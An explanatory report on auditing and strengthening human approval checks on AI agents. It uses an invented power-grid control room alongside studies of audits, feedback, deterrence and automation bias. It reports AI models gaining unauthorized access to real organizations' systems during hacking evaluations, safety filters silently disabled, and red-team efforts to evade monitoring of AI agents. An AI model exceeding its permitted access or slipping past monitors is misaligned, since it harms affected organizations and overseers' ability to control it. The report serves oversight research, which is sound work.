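| Engineers overlook crews far down a long list | Engineers approved four of the ten dangerous requests that a second reviewer found; each time, the crew was below the visible part of the list | Show crews on the affected line at the top of the request | Approval screen designer | 31 August |
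| Engineers read too fast at night | Typical review time is 12 seconds, or 29 with the auditor present | Move routine requests to the day shift | Head of network operations | 31 July |
| Training contradicts the manual | The manual requires the crew list for every request, the trainer only for high-voltage lines | Correct the training slides | Training manager | 31 July |

Matching operations with approvals could not have revealed the first problem, because the log recorded every unanswered request as approved. The auditor found it only by leaving a request unanswered and watching the breaker.

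### What old records revealed at Anthropic

Anthropic found several failures in 2026 by reviewing records of what its systems had done. The company and its partners test how well AI models can hack by giving them targets in a simulated network, which normally has no connection to the internet. After OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face during such a test, Anthropic looked for similar cases of its own.

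Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the review began on July 23 and covered 141,006 test runs. By the next day, staff had found three incidents in which a model had gained unauthorized access to an organization's real systems. The earliest was from April. Neither Anthropic nor the partner that provided the tests had known the internet connection was open, and the two affected organizations that Anthropic could reach hadn't noticed anything.

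Anthropic had generally run automated reviews on only a sample of its test records. The three incidents involved six runs, or about one in 23,500. A random 1% sample would have had about a 6% chance of including at least one of the six, and a 10% sample would have had a 47% chance. Sampling works well for estimating how often common events happen, but an auditor looking for rare ones has to review nearly all the records.

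The first search also missed an incident. Anthropic says it used an AI agent to find the relevant records because there were so many and it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. In August, while assembling records for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, staff found a set of runs that the search had left out. These included a fourth incident, from January, which had gone unnoticed for about seven months. An auditor should therefore establish how many records there ought to be, perhaps from computing bills or a partner's own count, before searching them.

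After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic searched about 481 million records, including many that had nothing to do with hacking. A first scan flagged 9.2 million records with signs of internet access, which Claude, Anthropic's AI model, then reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity. This is reassuring, but four cases are a small test. By the same arithmetic as for planted errors, finding all four supports, with 95% confidence, a detection rate of at least about 47%. The staff also knew about all four incidents when they designed the search, so it may have been especially good at finding similar ones.

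A longer gap affected the software filters meant to stop Claude from helping anyone build a biological weapon. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters didn't run on conversations with contractors who give feedback on the model's answers, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, an account of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. A setting meant only for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the logging of anything the filters would have flagged.

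These filters are automated, but a human approval step could fail in the same way. If one setting disables both a check and its log, the log won't show that the check is off. The auditor has to look at the setting itself, or send a test request and see whether anything stops it. The auditor also has to know that the path exists. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, published while the gap was still open, hadn't treated the contractors' platforms as a possible source of risk.

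Anthropic says it discovered the problem after the February report, according to Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité*, but it is unclear from press accounts what led to the discovery. An outside tip in April concerned a different failure on the same platforms, in which contractors had gained access to models they weren't supposed to use.

Anthropic still had the conversations, so it could partly make up for the missing log. It had a model reread everything people had written in the affected period, and the model flagged 1,197 conversations as high-risk. Of these, 757 came from the company's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate attempts to test the safeguards. Staff read the 62, plus 30 of the deliberate tests, and found no clearly concerning misuse. The company still concluded that there was "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues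 unknown to us".

### The case against audits

The accounting scholar Michael Power argued in *The Audit Society: Rituals of Verification* (1997) that audits often produce comfort instead of knowledge. Examining the work itself is expensive and requires expertise, so auditors examine the organization's system for controlling the work. The organization then produces the documents that auditors want to see. Either these documents have little to do with the real work, or people change the work to make it easier to audit. When something goes wrong anyway, people usually demand more audits.

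If an auditor of this kind examined only the control room's procedure and approval log, the network would pass, and its managers would worry less about the check even though nobody had tested it. Power mostly interpreted the spread of auditing in British public life and business and didn't measure how often audits fail, but he does explain why an organization might keep paying for an audit that finds nothing important.

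*Audit Masquerade* (Hutchinson, Dekker and Rae, 2024) examined the corrective actions that followed safety audits and found that they mostly dealt with paperwork and management systems, and seldom with hazards. This is strong evidence about where the effort went, but weaker evidence about what the auditors overlooked, since a well-run site might have few physical hazards left to correct. Correcting a document can also be worthwhile, for example when the manual and the training disagree about the crew list.

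The best answer to these criticisms is to test practice directly. If a breaker moves after a refusal, the check has failed, however good the procedure looks. An organization can also check its own audits for the same problem by counting how many corrections change something other than a document. On the invented page of findings, five of the six corrections change a permission, the software, the screen or the workload, and one changes the training slides. If nearly all the corrections in the next few audits are to documents, either the check has become very good or the auditor has stopped examining the check itself.

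Direct tests can become rituals too. An auditor might test refusals on the same breaker every quarter, with an engineer who knows what to expect, and report a perfect result. He should vary the breaker, the shift and the way he tries to get around the check. Managers should also ask him to describe a result that would have counted as a failure. If he can't, the audit didn't really test the check.

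### Whether inspections change behavior

An audit may find real faults without making anyone safer, but there is randomized evidence that workplace inspections reduce injuries. California's workplace safety agency chose some businesses in high-hazard industries at random for inspection. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of the inspected workplaces with 409 similar, eligible workplaces that were not chosen. Inspections reduced injury rates by 9.4% and the cost of injuries by 26%, with no detectable loss of jobs or sales.

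Because the agency chose at random, the difference is unlikely to come from inspectors visiting places that were already improving. But the finding carries over only partly to human checks on AI. State inspectors can impose fines, while a company's own auditor usually can't. An inspector can also see that a machine lacks a guard, and the guard stays in place once it's fitted, but nobody can see whether an engineer is really reading what she's supposed to check, and she may stop the next day. The study also measured inspections as a whole, so it can't separate the effect of finding faults from that of fines or advice.

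The effect is also small, which is another reason for modest expectations. If an engineer's catch rate had fallen to 50%, cutting the dangerous requests she misses by 9.4% would bring them down from about 37 a year to 33, still well above the 7 the designers expected. A well-aimed audit of a badly lapsed check could do much better than the average workplace inspection, but this study doesn't show that it would.

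Another experiment found that the choice of auditor can determine whether an audit's findings are true. Industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat had to have their pollution audited every year, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state regulator to change this for about half of 473 plants, selected at random (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). The regulator randomly assigned auditors to these plants and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a common pool. Other teams repeated some of the auditors' measurements, and in the second year the auditors also earned more for accurate reports.

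Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, while independent measurements showed that 59% did. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant met a standard. Plants under the new system also reduced their pollution, which suggests that they had been relying on lenient auditors.

The conflict of interest in this study seems likely to carry over to AI, since an auditor who wants to keep a client has a reason to be lenient whatever is being audited. The remedy may be harder to copy. The experiment changed who chose the auditor, who paid, how others checked the work, and eventually how much auditors earned for accuracy, so it doesn't show which change mattered most. Random assignment also requires enough qualified auditors, and few organizations can yet audit an advanced AI company. Repeating the measurements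 is easier. A second auditor could plant some errors of her own and check whether the catch rate is the same.

No published trial appears to have tested whether audits of human checks on AI improve those checks. A company with many teams of reviewers could run such a trial by auditing a randomly chosen half of the teams and having a separate group measure every team's catch rate six months later.

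### Internal, external and embedded auditors

An organization can use its own staff as auditors, hire outsiders for a limited time, or let outsiders work inside it permanently. The table compares what is typical of each arrangement, though a contract or law can change any entry.

| Auditor | Access | Independence | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal | Usually the widest, at any time | Weakest, because the organization controls her pay and career | Knows the systems and their history, but may have come to accept the same shortcuts |
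| External | Whatever the agreement or law allows, for a limited time | Stronger if someone else chooses and pays her | Can compare organizations, but has to learn how this one works |
| Embedded | Continuous, including ordinary days | Strong at first, but may weaken as she gets to know people | Learns the local work and remains an outsider for a while |

Internal staff often know the most about a system's weak points. A member of METR's staff spent three weeks in early 2026 trying to evade Anthropic's monitoring of its AI agents and found several new weaknesses, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, quotes the company's assessment that none was as severe as "the ones we were already aware of". If so, the insiders didn't need an outsider to find the worst problems. An outsider may still be useful, because she can ask why people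 who knew about a weakness hadn't fixed it.

External auditors depend on the access a company gives them. In September 2026, a member of Congress complained that Anthropic hadn't released the logs he had asked for after the July disclosures, and called the company's response "insufficient" (Casar, 2026). METR negotiated much more access for its own investigation of the incidents. Anthropic agreed to give it records from outside the period of the incidents and to let employees share confidential information with it. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks, and both sides must agree to any extension.

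Outside reviewers also need to see the material a company withholds from the public. Anthropic had both an internal team and METR review its trial risk report, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025). Both saw the passages removed from the public version, and Anthropic asked them to comment on whether the removals were appropriate (Anthropic, 2025). Letting auditors publish their opinion of the redactions makes it harder for a company to hide an awkward finding by claiming it must stay secret.

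A reviewer who works with the company's agreement can still reach an unfavorable verdict. Anthropic argued in one section of its February risk report that the risk of catastrophe from AI systems automating research and development was very low. METR (2026) concluded in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the report didn't adequately support this claim. But METR reviewed only that section, so it was unlikely to discover that the biological-weapons filters were off elsewhere. An independent auditor can do little about problems outside her assignment, so she should have some say in what it covers.

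External auditors who visit several organizations can also notice and question unusual practices that seem normal to insiders who have worked at only one. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), for example, describes work with nonpublic information and the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

Since April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request outside reviews of the company's risk reports and approve the reviewers, according to Anthropic (2026). The Trust is an independent body that helps choose Anthropic's board. Its role gives someone other than management a say, but the company still selects the reviewers whom the Trust approves, so the arrangement falls short of the one in Gujarat. The Next Web reports that, as of August, the Trust hadn't requested a review of the latest risk report.

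US nuclear plants have long had embedded auditors. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations resident inspectors at each operating plant and moves them after some years, partly so that they don't become too close to the people they inspect. Plants cover most of the Commission's costs through fees, but they can't choose their inspectors or withhold the money from one they dislike. Resident inspectors can still miss serious problems. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten a hole almost all the way through the steel lid of the reactor vessel, although resident inspectors had been at the plant for years.

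The invented network could use more than one kind of auditor. Its own audit team could do the quarterly work, with engineers from another district judging old decisions. Once a year, an outside auditor could repeat a random sample of the team's tests, including refusals, and investigate something the team hadn't thought to examine. The regulator or the board's safety committee should choose her and set her fee, because the control room's managers have the most to lose from what she might find.

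## Making corrections last after an audit

Audit findings alone don't restore a human check, because after the auditor leaves, the engineer still saves time by glancing at requests and still almost never sees any harm. Suppose the share of dangerous requests she catches has fallen to 50%, and each quarterly audit makes her read carefully enough to catch 90% for a month before she returns to 50%. She then catches 63% on average and misses about 27 dangerous requests a year, which is fewer than the 36 or 37 she would miss without audits but far more than the 7 that the designers expected.

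An organization can give reviewers feedback, retrain them, attach consequences to shortcuts, or change their workload. The right choice depends on what caused the problem. Feedback may help an engineer who doesn't know that she overlooks transformer faults, but it won't help one who knows what to look for and has only 12 seconds to look.

### Feedback to reviewers

Most of the evidence on feedback comes from medicine. *Audit and feedback*, a 2026 review by Cochrane, an international network that evaluates medical research, covers 292 randomized trials. In each trial, researchers, supervisors or colleagues told health professionals how their measured performance compared with a standard. Most recipients were physicians, and the trials mostly concerned prescribing and test ordering.

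In the 177 trials that compared feedback with no feedback, professionals who received feedback did what the standard required more often, by a median of 2.7 percentage points. The middle half of the results ranged from 0 to 8.6 points, so in at least a quarter of cases feedback had no effect or made things worse. When the reviewers gave larger trials more weight, the average improvement was 6.2 points (95% confidence interval 4.1 to 8.2). If an engineer's catch rate rose from 50% to 56.2%, she would miss about 32 dangerous requests a year.

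She might gain more than that, because feedback had larger effects where performance was poor to begin with and where researchers combined it with other measures, such as teaching or reminders. Cochrane also found larger effects when the feedback:

- covered the individual's own work instead of the team's;
- compared it with the best performers or a fixed target;
- involved a respected colleague whom the recipient already knew;
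- included a conversation as well as a written report;
- came with a specific plan for improvement and help in using it.

Comparing people with the average of their peers made no significant difference, nor did having recipients help write the plan. These findings mostly come from comparing trials with one another, so the trials with action plans may have differed in other ways. Trials that directly compared two kinds of feedback support only comparing people with their peers in some way and helping them find and act on the most important problems. The evidence stops in June 2020, and 39% of the trials had a high risk of bias.

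In the control room, a senior engineer could spend fifteen minutes with a colleague going through the planted errors she missed. He would show her the group's best score, without a name, and they would agree on one change, such as opening the crew list before reading the agent's reasons. He should be the one person outside her line of management who can see her results, so that the conversation doesn't become a performance review.

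### How long the improvement lasts

Few studies follow workers long enough to find out whether an improvement lasts. One exception, *Motivating Process Compliance Through Individual Electronic Monitoring* (Staats, Dai and colleagues, 2017), tracked hand-washing in 71 hospital units for up to three and a half years. Caregivers wore badges that recorded when they used a sanitizer dispenser. The units introduced the badges at different times, which helped the researchers separate the effect of monitoring from general trends in hand-washing.

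Use of the dispensers rose from 28.4 times a day per bed just before monitoring to 46 at its start, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Hospital Hand-Washing*. Workers without badges didn't change their habits. Use kept rising until month 20, then declined. After three years it was back to the level of the first month, which was still well above the level before monitoring. The researchers calculated that the whole gain would take about ten years to disappear at that pace.

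Nine units stopped monitoring individuals but continued to count dispenser use. Staats and colleagues expected some of the habit to remain, but hand-washing in these units fell to nearly a fifth below its level before monitoring began. The researchers suggest that the badges had displaced people's own motivation to wash their hands. This is plausible, but the nine units weren't chosen at random. Managers who gave up on the badges may also have stopped caring about hand-washing, and staff may have noticed this and washed less.

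Results also varied widely around the average. RFID Journal's *Researchers Say RFID-Related Process Improvements Require Managerial Commitment* reports that the biggest increase was 180%, and that hand washing at one hospital fell 75.6% from its peak after the badges were removed. Units whose staff already washed their hands more often gained more from monitoring, which Staats and colleagues attribute to stronger social norms. The Cochrane review suggests the opposite, since it found that feedback helped most where performance was poor. An organization therefore can't tell in advance which of its teams will respond best.

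A control room that retested its engineers six months after a correction could therefore get an excellent result during the rise and miss the later decline. It should keep retesting for at least two or three years, and be careful about stopping the planted errors just because scores look good.

A possible alternative is to monitor in short bursts. Becker's ASC's *How much does an electronic hand hygiene monitoring system affect compliance* reports that when researchers ran a hand-washing monitoring system for four weeks every six months, participation rose at the start of each period and then declined. This suggests that some of the effect comes from novelty, which wears off in weeks. But willingness to take part in monitoring doesn't show that people washed their hands, and control room staff who planted errors only in bursts would know little about the months in between.

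### Retraining with an AI that fails

Trainers usually warn reviewers that an AI system makes mistakes and tell them to check its work. Researchers in Berlin tested whether it helps to let people experience the mistakes as well.

In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey had 24 engineering students run a simulated spacecraft life-support system. When something broke, an automated aid sounded an alarm, identified the fault and recommended a repair. The researchers warned all the students that the aid could fail. During training, it missed two of ten faults for half of the students and worked perfectly for the other half.

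In the test that followed, the aid worked for the first nine faults and then missed the tenth. Of the students who had only heard the warning, 80% overlooked that fault, compared with 18% of those who had experienced misses in training. When the aid missed another fault soon afterwards, 22% of the first group and 18% of the second overlooked it. The first group had learned from one failure on the job what the second had learned in training, but on a real electricity network such a failure could kill someone.

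The improvement didn't carry over to a different kind of failure. At the end of the test, the aid sounded the alarm correctly but named the wrong fault, and 74% of the students followed its advice, with almost no difference between the groups. In a companion experiment by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, the aid failed in training by giving wrong diagnoses instead of missing alarms. As Bahner and colleagues describe it, people who had experienced wrong diagnoses checked later ones more thoroughly than people who had only been warned. But they didn't watch the system more closely when the aid reported nothing, so people seem to learn which part of a system to distrust.

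*Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010) reports a larger experiment, which measured whether 88 students followed bad advice in a similar simulation. Of the 44 whose aid had not failed before, 9 (20.4%) accepted a wrong diagnosis at the end. Of the other 44, whose aid had already given one wrong diagnosis at the beginning of the session, 2 (4.5%) did so. TheRewritten second group's trust in the aid slowly recovered as it gave correct advice, but they continued to check more of the data than the first group did.

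Five of the 11 who accepted the wrong diagnosis had opened every piece of data they needed to reject it, and four of these seem to have looked without properly taking in what they saw. Engineers trained to open the crew list may therefore open it and still approve. It would be better to have them state which crew is on the line before they answer.

*Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, concluded that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". Manzey also worked on the Berlin experiments, and the two claims are compatible if training makes the bias less common without eliminating it. The experiments had few participants, all students, and the effect had to last only a couple of hours. Nobody has shown that a failure seen during training still affects an engineer after 10,000 correct requests.

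For the invented network, the evidence supports short, repeated simulator exercises that cover each kind of mistake that matters. In one exercise, the agent could leave a crew out of its summary. In another, it could list the crew correctly but put them on the wrong line. After a single exercise about missing crews, the engineer might still trust everything else the agent tells her as much as before.

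### Consequences that are small and nearly certain

Training and feedback do little for a reviewer who knows how to read a request but chooses only to glance at it, so the organization has to make that shortcut less attractive. The inspection game showed that rare inspections deter a person who calculates the odds only if the penalty is severe. People who learn from experience are even harder to deter this way.

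Erev, Ingram and colleagues (2010), in *Continuous punishment and the potential of gentle rule enforcement*, begin with an enforcer who can't punish everyone. Suppose *N* people might break a rule and the enforcer can punish only *M* of them. Breaking the rule saves each person *C*, and the fine is *F*. If everyone breaks the rule and the enforcer picks whom to punish at random, breaking it pays as long as:

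C > F × M ÷ N

In their experiment, breaking the rule saved 2 points, the fine was 3, and the enforcer could punish one of four players per round. If all four broke the rule, each expected to lose only 0.75 points in fines, less than the 2 they saved. A player who broke it alone was certain to lose 3. Whether everyone follows the rule or everyone breaks it, no player gains by switching alone, so a group that has started to break the rule has little reason to stop.

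The researchers propose instead mildly punishing every violation from the start until the budget runs out. Nobody then gains by being among the first to break the rule, even if the fine only slightly exceeds the saving. They tested this on 80 students in groups of four, who chose between two unmarked buttons 200 times. One button always gave 1 point, and the other gave 3, or nothing if the enforcer punished the choice. Both policies allowed 200 punishments per group.

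Students broke the rule 67% of the time when the enforcer punished one person per round and 8% of the time when it punished the first 200 violations. The stricter policy also required far fewer punishments, about 56 per group compared with more than 190. Kleiman and Kilmer (2009), in *The dynamics of deterrence*, similarly conclude from theory that making punishment more likely can reduce the total amount of it by tipping a group from widespread violation to widespread compliance.

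The students didn't know that the buttons stood for obeying or breaking a rule, and they played for a few dollars. The experiment therefore tests how people learn from payoffs when conscience and fear of killing someone don't affect their choices.

The result fits what psychologists know about decisions from experience. Erev and colleagues cite an experiment in which most people who chose repeatedly preferred a 10% chance of losing 32 points to a certain loss of 3, although the gamble loses more on average. One explanation is that people judge by a few remembered outcomes. Suppose an engineer judges by her last ten shortcuts. If the organization detects one shortcut in 100, there is about a 90% chance that none of the ten had any consequence, and in that case a larger penalty would not change what she remembers. If the organization detects half, that chance falls to about 0.1%.

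Mild punishment fails if detection is too unlikely. In the researchers' computer simulations, players under the stricter policy broke the rule 11% of the time when the enforcer detected nine violations in ten, and 54% of the time when it detected one in ten. The fine in the second case was nine times as large to compensate. The policy's advantage largely disappeared when the chance of detection fell below about 30%.

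Field evidence is encouraging but less direct. Erev and colleagues also ran a test during seven university exams, each held in two rooms. In one room, supervisors drew up a seating map at the start, which could later serve as evidence against cheats. In the other, they waited 50 minutes to draw the map, which left them free to warn or move students early on. Students in the second room reported less cheating in all seven exams, but nobody measured actual cheating. In *Learning from Law Enforcement*, Dušek and Traxler (2020) tracked more than a million cars past speed cameras. Receiving a ticket reduced speeding by a third and repeat offenses by 70%, while higher fines added little.

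Research on workplace inspections partly contradicts this. *Scoping review on the effect of labour inspections on occupational health* cites studies in which high penalties made safety enforcement more effective and low ones didn't. *Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work* found larger effects where inspectors imposed penalties or citations than where they only inspected or advised. The difference may arise because these inspectors deal with companies, which can compare a fine with the cost of fixing a machine before deciding what to do. If the fine is smaller, a company can treat it as a fee. A driver or an engineer, by contrast, makes the same small choice many times and learns from what happens.

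If so, the network should treat its engineers and managers differently. An engineer saves about 28 seconds by glancing at a request instead of reading it. If she approves a forty-line request within five seconds, the software could return it and require a second reading after a one-minute wait. The shortcut would then always lose her more time than it saves, and nobody would have to reprimand her. She may learn to wait six seconds before she clicks, so this deters only the crudest shortcut, and the network has to plant errors to detect the others. A one-minute delay won't deter a manager who saves a salary by leaving a shift one engineer short. The consequence has to be larger than the saving, for example losing permission to run the agent on that shift.

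### Punishment and honest reporting

The more an organization punishes people for bypassing a check, the more reason they have to hide the bypass. Erev and colleagues warn of a similar effect, giving the example of a child who is punished heavily for a spelling mistake and learns to avoid writing. In the control room, engineers who expect punishment for every entry in the exception register will leave it empty, which makes it look as though nobody is bypassing checks.

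Suppose an engineer let the agent reconnect a line without approval, the penalty is 960 minutes of retraining and supervision, and the organization finds one in five unreported bypasses. She will spend 960 minutes on the penalty if she reports the bypass, but only 192 on average if she hides it. Raising the penalty increases both numbers, but hiding always has the lower expected penalty as long as the penalty is the same either way and detection is uncertain.

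The organization can solve this by protecting people who report bypasses, but not people who hide them. If reporting a bypass takes five minutes to fill in a form and has no other consequences, it is the better choice, even if the penalty for hiding one and the low chance of finding it stay the same. American aviation has followed this principle since the 1970s. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days to a system run by NASA can usually avoid a fine or suspension, but the protection doesn't cover accidents, crimes or deliberate violations.

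The protection needs limits, because engineers could otherwise bypass the check whenever they liked and file a report each time. It should cover the first report of a problem and any emergency, but not repeated use of a bypass after the organization has provided a workable alternative. The organization also has to define concealment narrowly, as deliberate acts such as switching off a log, entering a false reason or warning colleagues which requests are planted. Engineers who do these things can expect discipline, but one who forgets an entry after a hard night should get a reminder.

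People also stop reporting problems if nobody acts on their reports. In *Challenges for the smoking ban in Israeli pubs and bars*, an owner describes calling the city to ask for an inspector when customers smoked. The city began to ignore the calls, "so we stopped calling". One owner's account doesn't show how common this is, but an engineer who reports a slow approval screen three times and hears nothing could easily stop reporting it too.

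### Changes to workload

None of these measures helps an engineer who doesn't have time to read. Penalties would make matters worse, because they would punish her for something she can't avoid and give her a strong reason to hide it.

Long shifts can erode a routine. In an earlier study of more than 4,000 hospital caregivers, the same hand-washing researchers found that staff washed their hands on entering a room 43% of the time at the start of a 12-hour shift and 35% at the end, UCLA Anderson Review reports. The study covered 13.7 million occasions, too many for chance to explain the drop. However, the work late in a shift may differ from the work at its start. In the Dutch barcode study, nurses with more patients used far more workarounds. These comparisons suggest that a lighter load would help, but neither group of researchers tested this by reducing the load.

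In a position paper, Mitchell and colleagues recommend that organizations rotate the people who oversee AI agents and train them to recognize their own fatigue. They didn't test either proposal. Rotation seems more promising because it doesn't rely on tired overseers noticing their fatigue. A control room could easily try it by having two engineers swap between the approval queue and other work every two hours for a month, then comparing their catch rates with the previous month's.

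### Closing a finding

A finding is closed when a retest shows that the check works again. Completing the correction isn't enough, since a trainer can deliver a course and a programmer can install an update without any effect on what engineers catch. To close a finding, an organization needs five things:

1. *Cause.* The auditor gathers evidence for why the problem occurs, including evidence that could rule out his first guess.
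2. *Remedy.* It acts on that cause, and something else protects against the danger until the retest.
3. *Owner.* This is one named person with the budget and authority to carry out the remedy.
4. *Date.* The owner completes the remedy by then or explains the delay to someone senior.
5. *Retest.* Someone other than the owner repeats the test that revealed the problem, with a pass mark chosen beforehand. He repeats it again months later, in case the improvement fades.

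The audit of the invented network found that engineers typically took 12 seconds per request at night, but 29 with the auditor in the room. The auditor assumed they had too many requests, and the head of network operations agreed to move routine ones to the day shift by July 31. Before the change, the auditor planted one error a night for 30 nights, and the night engineers caught 16. He set a pass mark of 24. Until they passed, any request near a crew at night also needed a second engineer's approval.

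The move happened on schedule and cut requests from 45 a night to 35. In August, the engineers caught 17 of 30 planted errors and still typically spent 12 seconds on each review. A tracker that recorded only whether the owner had completed the remedy would have shown the finding as closed.

The auditor then looked at when the requests arrived. Thirty of the remaining 35 came between 5 and 6 in the morning, when crews also phoned in before starting work and the engineer had to write her handover report. The calls and the report took 54 minutes of that hour, leaving 6 minutes for 30 requests, or 12 seconds each. On the night the auditor watched, the engineer had let the phone ring. The ten routine requests that managers had moved to the day shift had come in during the quiet hours, when she had plenty of time.

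| | First attempt | Second attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Too many requests at night (assumed) | Requests, calls and the handover report compete for the same hour (from logs and phone records) |
| Remedy | Move routine requests to the day shift | A dispatcher takes the calls from 5 to 6, and the report moves to after 6 |
| Owner | Head of network operations | Head of network operations |
| Date | 31 July | 15 September |
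| Retest | August: 17 of 30 caught, 12 seconds per request | October: 26 of 30 caught, 27 seconds per request; January: 27 of 30, 26 seconds |
| Result | Finding stays open | Finding closed in January |

If the true catch rate had still been 57%, as in August, fewer than one in 1,000 tests would have shown the engineers catching 26 or more of 30. They also refused no more harmless requests than before, so they hadn't passed by refusing everything that looked unusual. If the second remedy had failed as well, the network would have had to consider redesigning the check itself.

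After closing the finding in January, the auditor continued to plant errors at night, but at a lower rate. The dispatcher costs the network an hour's pay every morning, and a future manager who sees months of good scores may question whether the post is still needed. The finding's record should therefore state that the scores depend on the dispatcher and that the network must repeat the test if anyone removes the post.

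## Deciding whether to repair, narrow or replace the human check

Some checks keep failing their retests, even when the organization looks carefully for the cause. The organization can then keep repairing the check with audits and reinforcement, narrow it so that people make fewer, more important decisions, or give routine review to an automated system.

| Response | Conditions that favor it | Evidence against it |
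|---|---|---|
| Repair | Reviewers catch planted errors when they have enough time, and earlier corrections lasted for months | The catch rate falls back soon after each audit |
| Narrow | People can't read all the requests, and a simple rule picks out most of the dangerous ones | Dangerous requests look like the others until someone reads them |
| Replace | An automated reviewer does better on the organization's own planted errors, and people can undo most of what it misses | The failures that matter most are too new or unusual to test |

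For *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), Bosch, Kazman and colleagues interviewed 18 senior practitioners in fields such as defense, banking and car manufacturing. They propose that the authority an organization gives an AI system should match its testing, technical containment and human oversight, and that a mismatch creates either danger or needless friction. They haven't tested this hypothesis, but it is a sensible reason to decide whether to repair, narrow or replace the human check for each kind of action instead of for the whole system at once.

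### Repairing the check

In their position paper, Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". They extend Bainbridge's argument about plant operators to people who oversee AI agents, and say the abilities that fade include critical judgment and awareness of what the agent is doing.

They also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often train AI systems on people's approval. If tired reviewers approve whatever reads smoothly, training may favor confident, easily skimmed summaries, which would make later reviewers even less careful.

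Much of their evidence concerns people who use AI for their own tasks, such as writing essays, and doesn't show how fast the people who oversee agents decline. But if they are right, an organization can't repair a check once and leave it alone, because the job itself keeps weakening the people who do it. They propose six groups of remedies:

| Group | One of their examples | How the control room could use it |
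|---|---|---|
| Strategic friction | The reviewer records her own decision before seeing the AI's | The engineer notes which breakers she would open, then reads the agent's plan |
| Decision design | The agent presents related actions together | She reviews a whole repair sequence instead of eight separate requests |
| Behavioral monitoring | The organization tracks whether the agent's style changes as the reviewer tires | An analyst compares the agent's summaries early and late in the shift |
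| Training and exercises | Reviewers regularly do the task without AI | Each engineer plans one switching sequence a week by hand |
| Workload and scheduling | Reviewers take compulsory breaks | The queue passes to a colleague every two hours |
| Role design | The reviewer doesn't benefit from approving | Nobody reviews requests for maintenance that she has to finish on time |

Some of these remedies, including breaks and planted errors, don't rely on the reviewer's judgment at the time. Mitchell and colleagues point out that such remedies can therefore keep working after her judgment has weakened.

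One of the three objections Mitchell and colleagues answer in the paper is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that users have to authorize an agent's actions, rather than evaluate results as they do with a search engine, and that agents are changing faster than people can adapt. They also cite people's own accounts of losing focus, which are weak evidence. The objection has some support, since experienced Claude Code users interrupt the agent more often than beginners do, even though they approve fewer actions individually.

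Another objection is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. The authors partly agree, but argue that evaluating an explanation takes the same skills that are weakening in reviewers, and that a better screen won't shorten an exhausting shift. This seems right, although a screen that makes the crew list easy to find could help the engineer more than a lecture on fatigue.

The last objection is that oversight will become unnecessary as developers get better at making AI systems do what people intend. Mitchell and colleagues reply that nobody has shown this will happen, and that training on people's preferences may reward agreeable answers over correct ones. They recommend automated checks for properties that require no judgment, but the objections they address don't include the possibility that a second AI system could review the agent better than a person can.

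Researchers have tested few of these remedies on people who oversee AI agents. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) reported encouraging results for warnings that interrupt the user and for practice with deceptive agents, though the results for practice rest on what participants said about their own caution. In the physicians' trial, noting down a decision first didn't help, but the physicians were judging single recordings, not an agent's actions. No published trial appears to have tested compulsory breaks, rotation or separate roles on people who oversee agents. Mitchell and colleagues describe two of their monitoring ideas as new, including the one in the table, and call for more research.

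### Narrowing the check

The case for narrowing the check is that people may pay more attention to a few important decisions than to hundreds of small ones. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of plans and 3% of single permission requests, which fits this idea. A plan describes what the agent intends to do before it starts work, whereas a request may be one line of code in the middle of a task, so users plausibly read plans more carefully.

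But plans may also deserve rejection more often than single requests. Suppose 60% of plans and 3% of requests are bad, and users reject only bad ones, catching 65% of the bad plans and all of the bad requests. They would be reviewing requests better than plans, despite rejecting a far smaller share of them. A fair comparison would put the same mistake in a plan for half of the users and in a single request for the other half, and count how many in each group notice it.

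People who carefully review one part of an AI agent's work don't necessarily review the rest as carefully. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. An action can delete data or expose a password without leaving any trace in the code, so an organization that drops approval of actions because its programmers review the code would miss such cases.

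The developers were volunteers rather than a representative sample, and they reported their own habits. Those who knew of security or privacy incidents approved actions without close review more often than those who didn't, so awareness alone doesn't seem to make people review more closely. The developers who knew of incidents may also use agents more and hear about more incidents as a result.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested whether people decide better when software asks them less often. 113 people without a software background supervised a simulated assistant for a day of email, travel and shopping. The assistant took 18 actions, 7 of which, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass, went beyond what the user had asked for.

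| Who decided | Prompts per person | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The person approved every action | 18 | 59.6% |
| A model allowed 8 actions and passed 10 to the person | 10 | 53.9% |
| The person set rules in advance to allow, ask about or forbid four kinds of action | 10.9 on average | 39.6% |

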